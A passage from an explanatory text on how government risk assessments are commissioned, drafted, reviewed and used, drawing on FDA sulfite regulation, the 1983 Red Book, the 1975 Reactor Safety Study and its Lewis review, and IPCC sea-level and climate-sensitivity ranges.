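# How government risk assessments of emerging technologies are drafted, revised and used

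## What a government risk assessment is and who shapes it

A government risk assessment is a report or test in which public authorities, or experts working for them, set out what harm something could cause and how likely that harm is. Governments have commissioned assessments of nuclear reactors, food additives, pesticides, the ozone layer, the climate and, more recently, artificial intelligence. According to Living Lab Radio (2019), an American public radio programme, the US National Research Council alone produced more than 200 such reports a year. The Council is the working arm of the US National Academies, a private body chartered by Congress that advises the federal government.

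Most assessments gather and weigh other people's research. Naomi Oreskes, a historian of science at Harvard, told Living Lab Radio that combining results from many fields also yields new insights. Many people have a chance to change the text well before officials act on it, reinterpret it or drop it.

### From commission to revision

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) followed the usual course when it assessed sulfites, compounds that stop food from discolouring. *Procedural Choices in Regulatory Science* (Jasanoff, 1993) describes how the agency came to restrict them. After doctors reported acute allergic reactions, some of them fatal, the FDA commissioned a federation of biological societies to analyse the reports and advise on how to classify the risk. The federation appointed an ad hoc panel to write the analysis, and almost all of the panel's members had already advised the FDA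 on sulfite sensitivity. An agency that goes back to experts it knows gets people who can start at once, but they may be less likely to tell it something it doesn't expect.

The panel read the medical literature and wrote a draft, which concluded that sensitive people, such as asthmatics, had cause for concern and that warning labels in restaurants and markets were the best response. Consumer groups, the food industry and scientists who worked on sulfite reactions then gave evidence at a public meeting to review the draft. Afterwards the panel kept its estimate that sulfites were safe for most people at the allowed doses but dangerous, to an unpredictable degree, for a few. However, it reversed its position on labels and advised the FDA to ban sulfites on some foods, above all fresh produce on salad bars. The FDA followed that advice, and its partial ban met no serious opposition.

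Longer assessments also need a summary for policymakers, which is usually the only part that decision-makers read. At the UN climate panel, government delegates must approve this summary line by line. The panel's authors also use calibrated language, which means fixed terms for probability, such as "likely" for at least 66 per cent. Work on an assessment can continue after publication, because new studies appear and agencies reopen old questions.

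Agencies differ in who writes the first draft. The FDA often has outside experts write it, as it did for sulfites. At the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), staff draft the assessments for air-quality standards and pesticides, then submit them to an outside panel that acts somewhat like a group of judges. Jasanoff warned that the later outside experts become involved, the more their views are likely to have diverged from the agency's.

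### Hazard, risk and the Red Book

A hazard is something that can cause harm. The risk also depends on how likely and how large the harm is at people's actual exposure. The National Academies' *The Nature of Risk Assessment* gives the example of a solvent with a toxic vapour. The hazard is the same wherever the solvent is used, but the risk is greater in a small, poorly ventilated room than outdoors because the vapour builds up to a much higher concentration.

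The standard vocabulary for risk assessment comes from a 1983 report that regulators call the Red Book. After public disputes over saccharin, asbestos and formaldehyde, Congress wanted to know whether the agencies that regulate chemicals should also continue to assess their risks. The FDA paid for the study, and the National Research Council appointed a committee of fourteen. Its members came from universities, consultancies, a trade union, the National Cancer Institute and elsewhere, including one from the chemical company American Cyanamid.

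In the National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), the committee defined risk assessment as the use of the available facts to establish what exposure to something does to people's health. Risk management is the decision about what to do: officials weigh the possible rules against one another and bring in engineering, cost and politics. The committee divided assessment into four steps:

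- Hazard identification: does the chemical cause a given illness at all?
- Dose-response assessment: how does the probability of illness change with the dose?
- Exposure assessment: who meets the chemical, at what strength and for how long?
- Risk characterization: how much illness should one expect in the exposed population, and how uncertain is that estimate?

The dose-response step is difficult because animal experiments cannot directly measure risks as small as those regulators often worry about. The largest animal experiment then on record used 24,000 animals, and its designers aimed only to find the dose that raises tumour incidence by 1 per cent. In a population of a million people, an extra risk of that size would mean 10,000 cancers. Regulators often worry about risks between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000, which would mean between 10 and 1,000 cancers in the same population. To estimate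 risks this small, assessors fit a mathematical curve to the results at high doses and extend it to low ones. Several curves fit the animal data about equally well but diverge at low doses. One has a threshold below which the chemical does no harm, while others imply some risk at every dose. Biology makes some curves implausible, but no feasible experiment can show which of the rest is correct.

So somebody has to choose, and the committee acknowledged that the choice is partly one of policy. It called such choices "risk assessment policy" and asked federal agencies to agree on them in advance, in written guidelines, so that nobody could pick a curve to suit a particular case.

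The committee recommended that agencies write their assessments down, have independent scientists review them, and keep the findings and judgements in them visibly separate from the political and economic reasons for a rule. It advised against moving assessment into a separate organisation. Its members argued that the basic problem was sparse data, which reorganisation would not fix, and that a distant body would be slower to answer regulators' questions. They had compared several agencies and found no clear advantage in any one structure, although they conceded that the agencies differed too much for a clean comparison.

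EPA's *NRC Risk Assessment Paradigm* still described the agency's framework in the 1983 terms when the agency archived its website in January 2021. By then, another National Academies committee had kept the four steps but wanted assessments to be more useful for decisions. According to Occupational Health & Safety's *Panel Calls for Changes to EPA's Risk Assessments* (2008), that committee proposed identifying the options for managing a risk before the assessment begins, so that analysts know which comparisons matter. This is sensible, and it also means that policy helps set the scientists' questions from the start.

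International bodies have often adopted the organisational split that the Red Book committee rejected. The UN's scientific committee on atomic radiation, founded in 1955, evaluates doses and health effects but sets no standards. In *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation*, Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues (2025) credited this arrangement with preserving the committee's authority through decades of geopolitical tension, but noted that it leaves the committee dependent on other bodies to act on its findings. The two positions are compatible because a national regulator needs timely answers to its own questions, whereas governments that distrust one another first need an assessor that none of them controls.

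### Regulatory science and boundary work

Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of law and science, has done most to explain why official assessments are so often disputed. She calls the work that goes into them regulatory science, meaning research and judgement that experts produce to support official decisions, under deadlines and legal rules that ordinary research does not have. Mark Rushefsky had used the phrase in 1986 (Nerlich, 2014), but Jasanoff's book *The Fifth Branch* (1990) treated regulatory science as a distinct type and contrasted it with university research. Regulatory scientists work in government and industry, and often leave their studies unpublished, while university scientists publish theirs. They also follow a statutory timetable rather than an open-ended one, and answer to Congress, the courts and the press rather than to their peers.

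Her account of Alar, a chemical that regulates plant growth, shows the difference. The EPA's pesticide office concluded from animal tests that Alar posed a significant cancer risk and should be taken off the market promptly. The agency's outside panel judged all of those tests too flawed to support a numerical estimate. In a university the disagreement would have led to more papers, but at the EPA it kept Alar on sale while the agency asked the manufacturer, Uniroyal, for more studies.

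On this view, advisory bodies both certify that the science behind a rule is respectable and help settle questions that science alone cannot answer. The sulfite panel did the latter when it considered who deserved protection and at what cost. Regulators badly need the scientific certification. *Contested boundaries in policy-relevant science* (Jasanoff, 1987) describes how opponents expose the weak points in scientific claims during rule-making, and how officials must then put together a plausible scientific case for what they propose.

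Boundary work is the effort of experts and officials to settle which questions count as science and which as policy, and so who gets to answer them. In the late 1970s, while the EPA was revising its limit for ozone in the air people breathe, its scientific advisers found fault with the evidence. The agency turned to a more sympathetic committee and argued that the meaning of "adverse health effect" was a policy matter, which it could decide without its regular advisers. Both positions are understandable. A doctor can measure a cough that passes within an hour, but not whether it should count as an adverse effect. The EPA's move led to a lawsuit and a good deal of criticism.

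At the next review, the EPA let its advisers discuss the definition, and they supported methods that had troubled their predecessors. Jasanoff took this as evidence that negotiation works better than court-like confrontation. She granted that the EPA had meanwhile improved its methods, so the friendlier procedure does not fully explain the advisers' support, and her wider argument rests on four short case histories. Her more general point, summed up in *Expertise and Regulatory Science*, is safer. She argued that people draw the line between science and policy while they give and take advice, rather than beforehand.

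### Why officials use some assessments and ignore others

A scientifically sound assessment can still be ignored. In *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries*, Cash, Clark and colleagues (2003) named three conditions an assessment must meet to have influence. Users must find it relevant to their decision (salient), technically believable (credible) and fairly produced (legitimate). It must meet all three conditions for several audiences at once, and Cash and colleagues stressed that improving an assessment on one condition can weaken it on another.

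The FDA's inquiry into the sweetener aspartame, another of Jasanoff's examples, shows this trade-off. Three scientists sat as judges and questioned expert witnesses, separately from the regulatory decision. They were good at finding out where the experts disagreed, but they concluded that the question of brain tumours needed more tests, which did little to help the FDA decide. Critics also suspected bias in the panel's membership. The FDA overrode the panel and approved some uses. In the Alar case, the problem was fairness, because environmentalists suspected the outside panel of siding with industry. The public came to trust an environmental group's risk estimate instead, although it rested partly on studies that the panel had discredited.

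Oliver and Pearce, in *Under what conditions is science considered relevant and authoritative in policymaking?*, also found that perceptions of these three qualities determine whether policymakers use evidence. However, the scheme explains outcomes better than it predicts them, because once officials have ignored an assessment, one can nearly always find an audience that thought it irrelevant or unfair.

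### Studying the assessors

*Discerning Experts* (Oppenheimer, Oreskes and colleagues, 2019) is the fullest study of how scientists reach their judgements inside assessments. It covers three cases: the US programme on acid rain that ran from 1980 to 1991, the assessments of ozone depletion since the 1970s, and the attempts between 1981 and 2007 to predict how far melting Antarctic ice would raise the sea. These involved hundreds of scientists and budgets of tens to hundreds of millions of dollars.

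*Discerning Experts* reconstructs the deliberations after the event, using archives, published records and 47 interviews with 42 leading participants, held between 2009 and 2011, according to a review by Stewart (2021). The acid rain programme had ended nearly two decades earlier, long enough for participants to remember events as tidier than they were, and the archives are the main protection against that.

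They found no consistent standard for separating facts from values. Many of the scientists tried to avoid policy by keeping to technical matters, and came to prefer international assessments because they expected outsiders to see these as more objective than national ones. Stewart objected that the book generalises freely about "science" and "policy" from three cases, seen mostly from the American side, and that its broad lesson was not new. Both objections are fair. The book is valuable for its detail about how particular groups arrived at particular sentences and numbers.

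### What assessors can see

Assessors need access to data about the technology, which they can get in four ways. Published studies are open to anyone, and the sulfite panel began with them. Company experts can share unpublished knowledge as panel members or witnesses; the Red Book committee took information from people at Shell, Monsanto and Procter and Gamble. A company may let outsiders test its product on terms both sides accept, but it is free to refuse. The law can also require a company to hand over records.

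Assessors' legal powers vary a great deal even within one country. A National Academies text on the steps of risk assessment contrasted two American statutes. Under one, a company that wants to register a pesticide must meet standard data requirements. Under the other, assessors who examine a new industrial chemical before manufacture face restrictions on the data they can obtain or the time they have. Relying on company knowledge is difficult because the people who know most about a product often have an interest in the assessment's outcome. Velasco and colleagues still urged scientific panels to draw on the private sector, with safeguards against conflicts of interest.

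Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The companies that build these models hold most of the evidence about them, so an assessor who relies on published studies sees only what the companies and outside researchers have been able and willing to release. How much more a government can learn depends on whether company experts will talk to it, whether the developer will agree to a test, and whether the law gives it a right to the company's records.

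## The US Reactor Safety Study of 1975

In 1972 the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) asked a team of engineers to estimate how often nuclear power reactors would have serious accidents and how many people those accidents would harm. The AEC's successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), published the resulting *Reactor Safety Study* in 1975. Engineers also call it WASH-1400, after its report number, or the Rasmussen report, after its director, Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It was the first full-scale probabilistic risk assessment, a method of calculating the probability of a rare accident from the failure rates of the parts and people involved.

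### An accident nobody could count

The AEC both regulated and promoted nuclear power, and its previous estimate of the danger, from 1957, did not help it with promotion. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* reports that Brookhaven National Laboratory calculated that a reactor could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in damage if it suddenly lost its cooling water and both the emergency cooling and the containment building failed. The AEC polled experts and put the chance of such an accident at around one in a million per reactor per year, but admitted that nobody knew the true figure or ever would.

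Officials had two reasons to want a better answer. They hoped to convince the public that accidents were very unlikely, but until the late 1960s engineers had neither the data nor an accepted method to prove it, according to *The Reactor Safety Study*, a short account by NRC historian Thomas Wellock. The AEC also had to advise Congress on the Price-Anderson Act, which committed the government to help compensate the public after a nuclear accident. The AEC presented the study as a basis for its advice on extending or changing the Act, according to a policy statement that Hendrie (1979), a later NRC chairman, sent to Congress.

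Rasmussen's team could not estimate the risk of a large release of radioactivity by counting past accidents. Such a release requires a core melt, in which the reactor's fuel overheats and melts, and American commercial reactors had run for a total of about 200 reactor-years (one reactor operating for one year) without one. That record ruled out only a very high accident rate. If cores melted once in every 67 reactor-years, there would still be about a 5 per cent chance of seeing no melt in 200.

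The NRC study took three years, about $4 million and 60 people. About ten worked for the AEC, including the staff director, Saul Levine, and several safety specialists on loan from its regulatory side who knew the plants in detail. Most of the others came from contractors and national laboratories. Boeing provided expertise in fault trees, and Aerojet Nuclear collected data on failures. The techniques came from the Defense Department and NASA. Many of the failure rates for equipment and human error came from other industries, because reactors had had too few failures to estimate rates from. The team reported directly to the commissioners and took no instructions beyond its charter, but it worked at AEC headquarters with AEC funding.

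The Reactor Safety Study examined two plants closely, Surry 1 in Virginia and Peach Bottom 2 in Pennsylvania, and applied the results to the 100 reactors expected to be running by about 1980.

### Event trees and fault trees

An event tree runs forwards in time. The analyst starts with one failure, such as a burst cooling pipe, and asks in turn whether each safety system works. For example, does the plant still have electric power, does the emergency cooling start, and does the containment building hold? Each question splits the tree into branches for success and failure. One path through the tree is an accident sequence, and its probability is that of the first failure multiplied by that of each answer along the path. Suppose, for illustration, that a pipe bursts once in 1,000 reactor-years and that emergency cooling then fails once in 100 times. The two happen together once in 100,000 reactor-years.

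The difficulty is finding the "once in 100", since few people have ever watched a whole emergency cooling system fail. For this the analyst draws a fault tree, which runs backwards from the failure to its causes. At the top stands the unwanted event, "no emergency water reaches the core". Underneath, the analyst writes down the ways in which it could come about and joins them with two kinds of link:

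- An "or" link means that any one cause is enough. If the water tank is empty or the main valve is stuck, no water flows. For rare causes, the analyst can add the probabilities.
- An "and" link means that all the causes must occur together. If either of two pumps could do the job alone, both must fail. When the failures are independent, the analyst multiplies the probabilities.

The analyst repeats this for each cause until the tree reaches parts or actions whose failures somebody has counted, such as a pump that does not start or a valve left shut after maintenance. The analyst then works back up the tree to calculate a figure for the whole system, which goes into the event tree.

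Rasmussen's team added up the sequences that ended in a melted core and estimated how much radioactivity each would release. They then ran 140,000 combinations of release, weather and nearby population through a computer to estimate the harm to people, allowing for evacuation.

### When backups fail together

Multiplying probabilities under an "and" link makes backup systems look very safe, but the method is easy to misuse. If two backup pumps each fail once in 100 demands and their failures are independent, both fail together once in 10,000 demands (1/100 × 1/100).

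Now suppose that a tenth of each pump's failures have a cause that disables both, such as a fire or a mistake by the maintenance crew. Over a million demands, each pump fails 10,000 times. In 1,000 of those cases, the shared cause disables both pumps. The other 9,000 failures of each pump are independent and coincide by chance about 81 times. The pumps therefore fail together about 1,081 times in a million, or roughly once in 900 demands, which is eleven times the rate found by simple multiplication. A third pump would help much less than expected if the same fire could reach it.

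Engineers call this common-cause or common-mode failure. Rasmussen's team called it the most uncertain area of the study. They observed that earlier reliability estimates had been implausibly low compared with experience. They made a large effort to account for dependence between failures, but one of their methods became notorious.

In an official review of the study, *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) criticized how it estimated the chance that three neighbouring control rods would all fail. Control rods stop a reactor's chain reaction when they slide into the core. A single rod fails about once in 10,000 times. If the three were independent, they would all fail once in a trillion times. If one in every 100 single-rod failures meant that all three had failed, the figure would be one in a million. Rasmussen's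 team treated these figures as lower and upper bounds and took the square root of their product, which is one in a billion. An ordinary average of the two bounds is about one in two million, or 500 times higher.

The reviewers wrote that the arbitrariness of this procedure "boggles the mind", since nobody had reason to think the truth lay at that midpoint. They preferred to start from operating records. A test at one reactor in Germany had found the whole shutdown system out of action, and the reviewers used this to derive a failure rate of about 6 in 100,000 demands, four to five times the study's estimate. They remarked that the control-rod calculation mattered no more to the study's conclusions than many others. It attracted more criticism because its mathematics was explicit enough to attack, whereas disputes over engineering judgement tended to end with each side calling the other wrong.

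### One in 20,000, and a meteorite

The study's central estimate was one core melt in about 20,000 reactor-years. With 100 reactors running, that meant a 1 in 200 chance of a core melt each year. Rasmussen's team expected most core melts to do little harm outside the plant, because the containment building would hold back much of the radioactivity and because many reactors stand in thinly populated places. An accident would kill large numbers of people soon afterwards only if a big release coincided with bad weather and a large population downwind.

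The executive summary set these results beside familiar dangers. Its table of accidents that kill 1,000 or more people in the United States included these estimates:

| Event | Expected frequency |
|---|---|
| Hurricane | once in 25 years |
| Earthquake | once in 50 years |
| Air crash | once in 2,000 years |
| Meteorite impact | once in 1,000,000 years |
| Accident at any of 100 reactors | once in 1,000,000 years |

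The comparison with meteorites made the result easy to remember, but it covered only people who would die within about a year of the accident. Radiation also causes cancers that appear much later. Elsewhere, the summary estimates that an accident with a chance of one in a million per reactor per year would cause fewer than ten early deaths but 170 additional cancers a year, most of them over a few decades, for a total of several thousand cases.

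The Reactor Safety Study left later illness out of the comparison because it had no matching figures for hurricanes or air crashes. It also noted that the exposed population would have about 17,000 cancers of the same kinds each year without an accident, so doctors could hardly detect the increase. Both points are true, but several thousand extra cancers are a large harm, and a reader who remembered only the meteorite comparison would not know about them.

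The summary also understated the study's uncertainty. Rasmussen's team thought the true probabilities could be five times higher or lower than their estimates. The summary gives this range in notes beneath the graphs, but its text gives the one-in-20,000 figure without a range. In its 1972 instructions, the AEC itself had predicted that the results would "of necessity" be imprecise in some respects. Rasmussen's team kept risk assessment formally separate from risk management by leaving society at large to decide whether the risk was acceptable. But a list of comparisons in which reactors come out safest makes the risk seem obviously acceptable.

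The NRC's press release went further. According to the policy statement that Hendrie sent to Congress, the release announced that nuclear plants were about 10,000 times less likely to produce fatal accidents than other human activities, and it quoted the then-chairman calling the report "soundly based and impressive".

### The draft and its critics

The AEC had published a draft in August 1974 and asked for comments from federal agencies, environmental groups, lawyers, reactor manufacturers and electric utilities, and it received about 90 letters. The regulatory staff who later moved to the NRC called the draft a "significant breakthrough" and thought it generally overstated the probability of accidents. A study group of the American Physical Society objected in 1975 that the draft had badly underestimated later cancer deaths. Rasmussen's team revised the report and added an appendix that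 answered the comments.

The Reactor Safety Study was still under revision when a fire broke out at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama on 22 March 1975. The fire burned through cables and disabled safety systems that the designers had meant to be independent of one another. At the worst point, the operators had lost control of all eleven relief valves, and their only source of extra water was a pump meant for another purpose. They repaired the valves in time and shut the reactor down safely.

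The fire was the kind of shared-cause failure that had worried the critics, and the study had not identified fire as an important way for an accident to begin. In a new appendix, the team estimated a 1 in 300 chance that the fire would have melted the core, assuming that the last four valves could have failed at random at any moment. Lewis and colleagues found that these valves had failed because the tank of compressed air that operated them had run out. They noted that, by the same mathematics, a car that had once covered 250 miles on a full tank would have a 15 per cent chance of covering 500 on the next.

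Criticism grew after publication. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Risks of Nuclear Power Reactors* (1977) challenged the government's use of the study as proof that reactors were safe. Morris Udall, who chaired the House committee responsible for nuclear regulation, wrote to the NRC with misgivings, especially about the executive summary. In July 1977 the NRC appointed a seven-member review group led by Harold Lewis, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara. The NRC deliberately chose a mix of the study's critics, its defenders and people who had taken no part in the argument. One member came from the electricity industry's research institute and another from the Environmental Protection Agency.

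### What the Lewis report faulted and praised

Lewis's group reported in September 1978 that it could not tell whether the core-melt estimate was too high or too low. It was certain that the uncertainty was larger than the study had claimed, but could not say by how much. Lewis repeated the point on television, in The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, and added that he thought Rasmussen agreed.

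Some of the study's errors overstated the danger of reactors. Rasmussen's team had given operators too little credit for improvising, which had saved Browns Ferry, and had often chosen cautious values where the data were uncertain. Other errors understated the danger. The team had handled shared causes of failure poorly, could not show that it had found every important accident sequence, and had applied results from two plants to a hundred without allowing for the differences. Many reactors, for example, lacked an automatic pump shut-off that cut the calculated chance of one kind of core melt tenfold at the boiling-water plant in the study.

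To estimate cancers, Rasmussen's health advisers had assumed that a given dose of radiation adds a fixed number of cases. If radiation instead multiplies the existing cancer rate, which rises steeply with age, the predicted number would be 1.5 to 4 times higher, depending on how long the effect lasts. Lewis and colleagues, none of whom was a biologist, did not choose between these theories, but they concluded that the advisers had represented too narrow a band of scholarly opinion and that this had made the range of estimates too narrow.

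The reviewers severely criticized how the report had been written and reviewed. The full report was nearly a foot thick, and readers could seldom follow a calculation from beginning to end, so outside experts could not check it properly. The authors had ignored or sidestepped some sound criticisms of the draft. The reviewers had some sympathy, because the careful comments had been hard to pick out from the many careless ones, but they also said that part of the NRC's staff had drifted towards a "siege mentality".

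The group criticized the executive summary most, finding that it was written for the public rather than decision-makers, in a "generally soothing tone". It was by far the most widely read part of the report, yet it did not convey the full consequences of an accident or the uncertainty of the probabilities. Lewis told the commissioners that it was not a summary of the report and should never have been published as part of it.

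The group nevertheless thought the method sound and wanted the NRC to use it more. It considered WASH-1400 still the most complete picture of reactor accidents available. WASH-1400 had already exposed a faulty valve arrangement that was the largest single contributor to the risk of a core melt at one type of reactor, and the problem had since been addressed at the reactors concerned. It had also found that small leaks, human error and routine disturbances contributed a good deal to the overall risk, and the group complained that the NRC had not changed its research or rules to match.

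These two verdicts are compatible because an error that affects every sequence in the same way makes the total wrong without changing the ranking. An analyst can therefore often learn which weakness to fix first without knowing how often the core will melt. One member, the Princeton physicist Frank von Hippel, also questioned whether anyone could apply the method to such a complex machine well enough to be confident that the risk was far lower than experience alone had established.

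### Three Mile Island

On 18 January 1979 the NRC accepted the group's findings. In the statement that Hendrie sent to Congress, the commissioners withdrew any past endorsement of the executive summary and said they no longer considered the study's estimate of overall risk reliable. They ordered the staff to include the Lewis report with all future copies and to find out which past licensing decisions had relied on the study's numbers.

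The same statement supported wider use of probabilistic risk assessment in regulation, provided the data were good enough. Staff could still use the method to compare designs or rank accident sequences. Many of them seem to have overlooked this part of the statement. Tom Murley, who later ran the NRC's reactor regulation office, recalled "a chilling effect on the staff".

Ten weeks later, on 28 March, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted. Rasmussen's team had singled out this combination of a small leak made worse by human error, and the Lewis group had urged the NRC to take it more seriously six months before the accident. Very little radioactivity escaped and nobody died of radiation sickness, which also fits the study's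 view that most core melts would do limited harm to the public.

This is the best defence of the study. It strongly supports the ranking of accidents, but gives less support to the headline estimate of one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years. Lewis's group had counted about 300 reactor-years of commercial experience with the largest reactors by 1978. At the estimated rate, the chance of a core melt in that time was about 1.5 per cent. At five times that rate, the top of the study's range, it was about 7 per cent. One accident cannot establish the rate, but this one gave no reason to think the estimate was too high.

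Historians have paid more attention to why the AEC wanted a number at all. Wellock, writing for the NRC, argued that some officials meant from the start to prove reactors safe by comparing meltdowns with other disasters, and that the summary presented very low probabilities more confidently than the data justified. Rodney Carlisle, another historian, called the method an engineering success and a public relations failure in the title of a 1997 article. John Downer, a sociologist of technology, goes further, arguing that no assessment can establish failure rates this low with the certainty officials claim.

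The view that the study was meant to promote nuclear power explains the executive summary and the press release very well. It explains the eleven technical appendices less well. The team set out its methods there in the hope that readers would review them critically, and most of what the NRC later wanted to keep came from those appendices. An agency that wants to reassure the public can still pay for useful engineering. That motive did most of its damage when engineers turned their results into a message for people who would never read the appendices.

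After Three Mile Island, the official inquiries called for more risk assessment, and by 1982 the NRC's chairman, Nunzio Palladino, considered it important for licensing, new designs and deciding what to inspect. The NRC produced a successor to WASH-1400 to help carry out its policy on severe accidents. The commissioners asked for a formal peer review of the new study, and in June 1989 the agency set up a committee of American and foreign experts to conduct it. The NRC says risk assessment now plays a major role in its work, and it combines the calculated probabilities with engineering judgement.

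## How climate scientists settled on numbers for sea level and warming

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is the United Nations body that assesses climate research for governments. Rasmussen's team calculated its own accident rates for reactors, but the IPCC's rules do not let its authors do new research. They have to review what other scientists have published and turn it into ranges that governments can use. The evidence varies from decades of measurements to a handful of papers with conflicting results.

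The panel completes a full assessment every five to seven years. Working Group I covers the physical science, Working Group II the effects on people and nature, and Working Group III ways to limit climate change. As Herrando-Pérez (2019) explains, "contributing authors" supply the text, data and graphs for a chapter, while "lead authors" combine this material and respond to expert reviewers.

Lead authors have to leave out more and more of the research. *The role of artificial intelligence in climate change scientific assessments* (Al Khourdajie, 2025) reports that the studies cited in the first IPCC assessment amounted to 60 per cent of the climate studies in a large research index. By the sixth assessment the share was around 15 per cent, although part of the fall may be only because authors now pick better papers.

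### Words that stand for probabilities

These are the main terms in the IPCC's calibrated language:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99 to 100 per cent |
| Very likely | 90 to 100 per cent |
| Likely | 66 to 100 per cent |
| About as likely as not | 33 to 66 per cent |
| Unlikely | 0 to 33 per cent |
| Very unlikely | 0 to 10 per cent |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0 to 1 per cent |

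IPCC authors can write "more likely than not" for anything above 50 per cent. A separate scale, from "very low" to "very high" confidence, rates the quality of the evidence and how far experts agree about it. The IPCC's 2007 report called it "likely" that intense tropical storms had become more active in some regions since 1970, but only "more likely than not" that people had contributed to the trend. A later IPCC special report gave the human contribution "low confidence".

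The scale defines the words, but the author team still judges the probabilities collectively. A "likely" range is also weaker than it sounds, because there may be a one in three chance that the true value lies outside it. If that chance is split evenly between the two ends, there may be a one in six chance that the value lies above the range. An engineer who builds a sea wall for the top of a likely range may be accepting that one in six risk.

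### The ice that the 2007 range left out

If the West Antarctic ice sheet broke up, the sea would rise by 3 to 6 metres. The breakup would take between a few centuries and a few millennia. An ice sheet can lose ice by melting at the surface or by flowing faster into the sea and breaking off as icebergs. Computer models predicted surface melting reasonably well but were poor at predicting changes in flow over decades.

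In the 2001 report, IPCC authors judged that the West Antarctic ice sheet would be stable until 2100. They also gave an upper estimate of how fast it might break up later, but called it highly uncertain. *The rapid disintegration of projections* (O'Reilly, Oreskes and Oppenheimer, 2012) uses interviews and IPCC documents to trace how that agreement collapsed before the next report. New observations had shown parts of the ice sheet changing much faster than the models simulated. Some experts attributed this to short-term noise, but many West Antarctica specialists began to reconsider their views about the ice sheet's future.

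The authors of the 2007 report then had at least four options, according to Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013), in *Climate change prediction*:

- They could use the existing ice models and warn readers about their faults.
- They could make rough estimates by several simpler methods and publish them all.
- They could publish a range without the extra ice flow and call it a probable lower bound.
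- They could calculate the better-understood contributions and assume that the ice sheets would keep flowing into the sea at about the recent rate.

The writing team based its numbers on the better-understood contributions to sea-level rise, which were the expansion of seawater as it warms and the melting of mountain glaciers and the surfaces of the ice sheets. Simpler methods of estimating ice flow were just appearing and had not been peer reviewed. Two important papers missed the deadline, although the team had seen some of their results. Several team members later told interviewers that they had made the best judgement possible at the time.

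The resulting range was a rise of 0.18 to 0.59 metres by the end of the century. The table labelled this a "model-based range excluding future rapid dynamical changes in ice flow". According to the text, understanding of these processes was limited and there was "no consensus on their magnitude". The top of the range would rise by 0.1 to 0.2 metres if ice flow increased in step with temperature, and larger values could not be excluded.

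A careful reader could therefore have learned that the range left something out. But O'Reilly and colleagues observed that many readers remembered the numbers and paid less attention to the caveat, much as readers of the Reactor Safety Study could miss the error ranges in the notes beneath its graphs. The researchers did not measure this effect, and they called for closer study of how policymakers use such figures.

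The four most recent major reports that gave a sea-level range treated ice flow differently:

| Report | Projected rise | Period | Rapid ice flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 0.09–0.88 m | 1990 to 2100 | West Antarctica judged stable until 2100 |
| 2007 | 0.18–0.59 m | 1980–1999 to 2090–2099 | Future acceleration left out |
| 2013 | 0.26–0.82 m | 1986–2005 to 2081–2100 | Estimate included; a collapse could add several tenths of a metre |
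| 2021 | 0.28–1.01 m | 1995–2014 to 2100 | Estimate included; a rise approaching 2 m not ruled out at very high emissions |

These ranges use different periods and emission scenarios, so they cannot be compared directly. The fall in the top figure from 0.88 to 0.59 metres was misleading. The 2007 report gave a narrower range mainly because scientists knew more about other contributions. The middle of each scenario's range had hardly moved, and the news from Antarctica had become more worrying.

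Ice loss was still hard to estimate in 2013. When the authors compared their models with the sea-level rise of the past century, they added a steady loss from the ice sheets, using a value they called "illustrative" because nobody knew the true one. RealClimate (2013), a blog by climate scientists, pointed out that one version of the comparison also added the observed ice loss since 1990, which the models had not predicted.

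### How author teams reach agreement

The new observations were the main reason for the omission in 2007, but O'Reilly and colleagues found that how the IPCC organised the work also made agreement harder. The panel had changed its writing teams and chapter structure, and its reports now attracted much more public attention. West Antarctic specialists, who had once compared results at informal workshops (O'Reilly 2009, *Assessing Assessments*), now had to agree on a public number by a deadline.

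Other IPCC teams had handled disagreement differently. Those who assessed how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide published the full spread of plausible results. Working Group II gave a range for the ice sheets' long-term contribution to sea level and stated its confidence in that range. So the IPCC's rules did not force Working Group I to leave out the ice sheets.

None of the people interviewed mentioned pressure to reach a consensus, but a group that wants to speak with one voice can end up with a narrow range without it. Suppose ten authors all accept that the sea could rise by 20 to 60 centimetres, and three of them also think 150 centimetres is possible. The range all ten will sign is 20 to 60. *Discerning Experts*, a study by Oppenheimer, Oreskes and their co-authors, calls this habit of seeking one voice univocality. It removes both high and low outliers, but most of the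 outlying estimates for ice sheets were high.

They also found value judgements in the technical work. Stewart cites their example of West Antarctica, where assessors had to consider both whether the ice sheet was melting and how dangerous that would be. The default in the 2007 range, which held ice flow constant, involved a similar judgement. It is reasonable if publishing a figure that is too high seems worse than publishing one that is too low. People who have to protect a coastal city might well choose differently.

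Scientists disagreed about whether the range was well chosen. Skeptical Science, a website that explains climate research, summarises the dispute. Stefan Rahmstorf and others objected that sea level rise was already accelerating and that the range did not reflect this. Susan Solomon, who had co-chaired Working Group I, and her colleagues replied that the report had openly stated that there was no consensus about fast ice loss.

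The climate scientist Judith Curry, who often criticises the IPCC, thought its authors had acted honestly. In *On the rapid disintegration of projections* (2012), she blamed overconfidence in 2001 and a failure in 2007 to explain what had changed. She would have published every plausible estimate, including rough ones, with a verbal rating of how likely each was. O'Reilly and colleagues suggested something similar, and van der Sluijs (2010) complained more broadly that the IPCC's search for consensus hides dissent. The 2021 report went some way towards what Curry proposed. It kept a likely range that topped out at about 1 metre and separately described, with low confidence, a rise approaching 2 metres. Planners can use both figures, whereas the nearest equivalent in 2007 was a statement that larger values could not be excluded.

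### Why 1.5 to 4.5 degrees lasted so long

Climate sensitivity is how much the Earth's surface eventually warms if the carbon dioxide in the air doubles. The standard estimate dates from July 1979, when a US National Academy of Sciences committee led by the meteorologist Jule Charney met. Hansen (2024), whose climate model the committee consulted, recalls that the committee met for only five days and that Charney chose sensitivity because it was a narrow enough question to address in that time.

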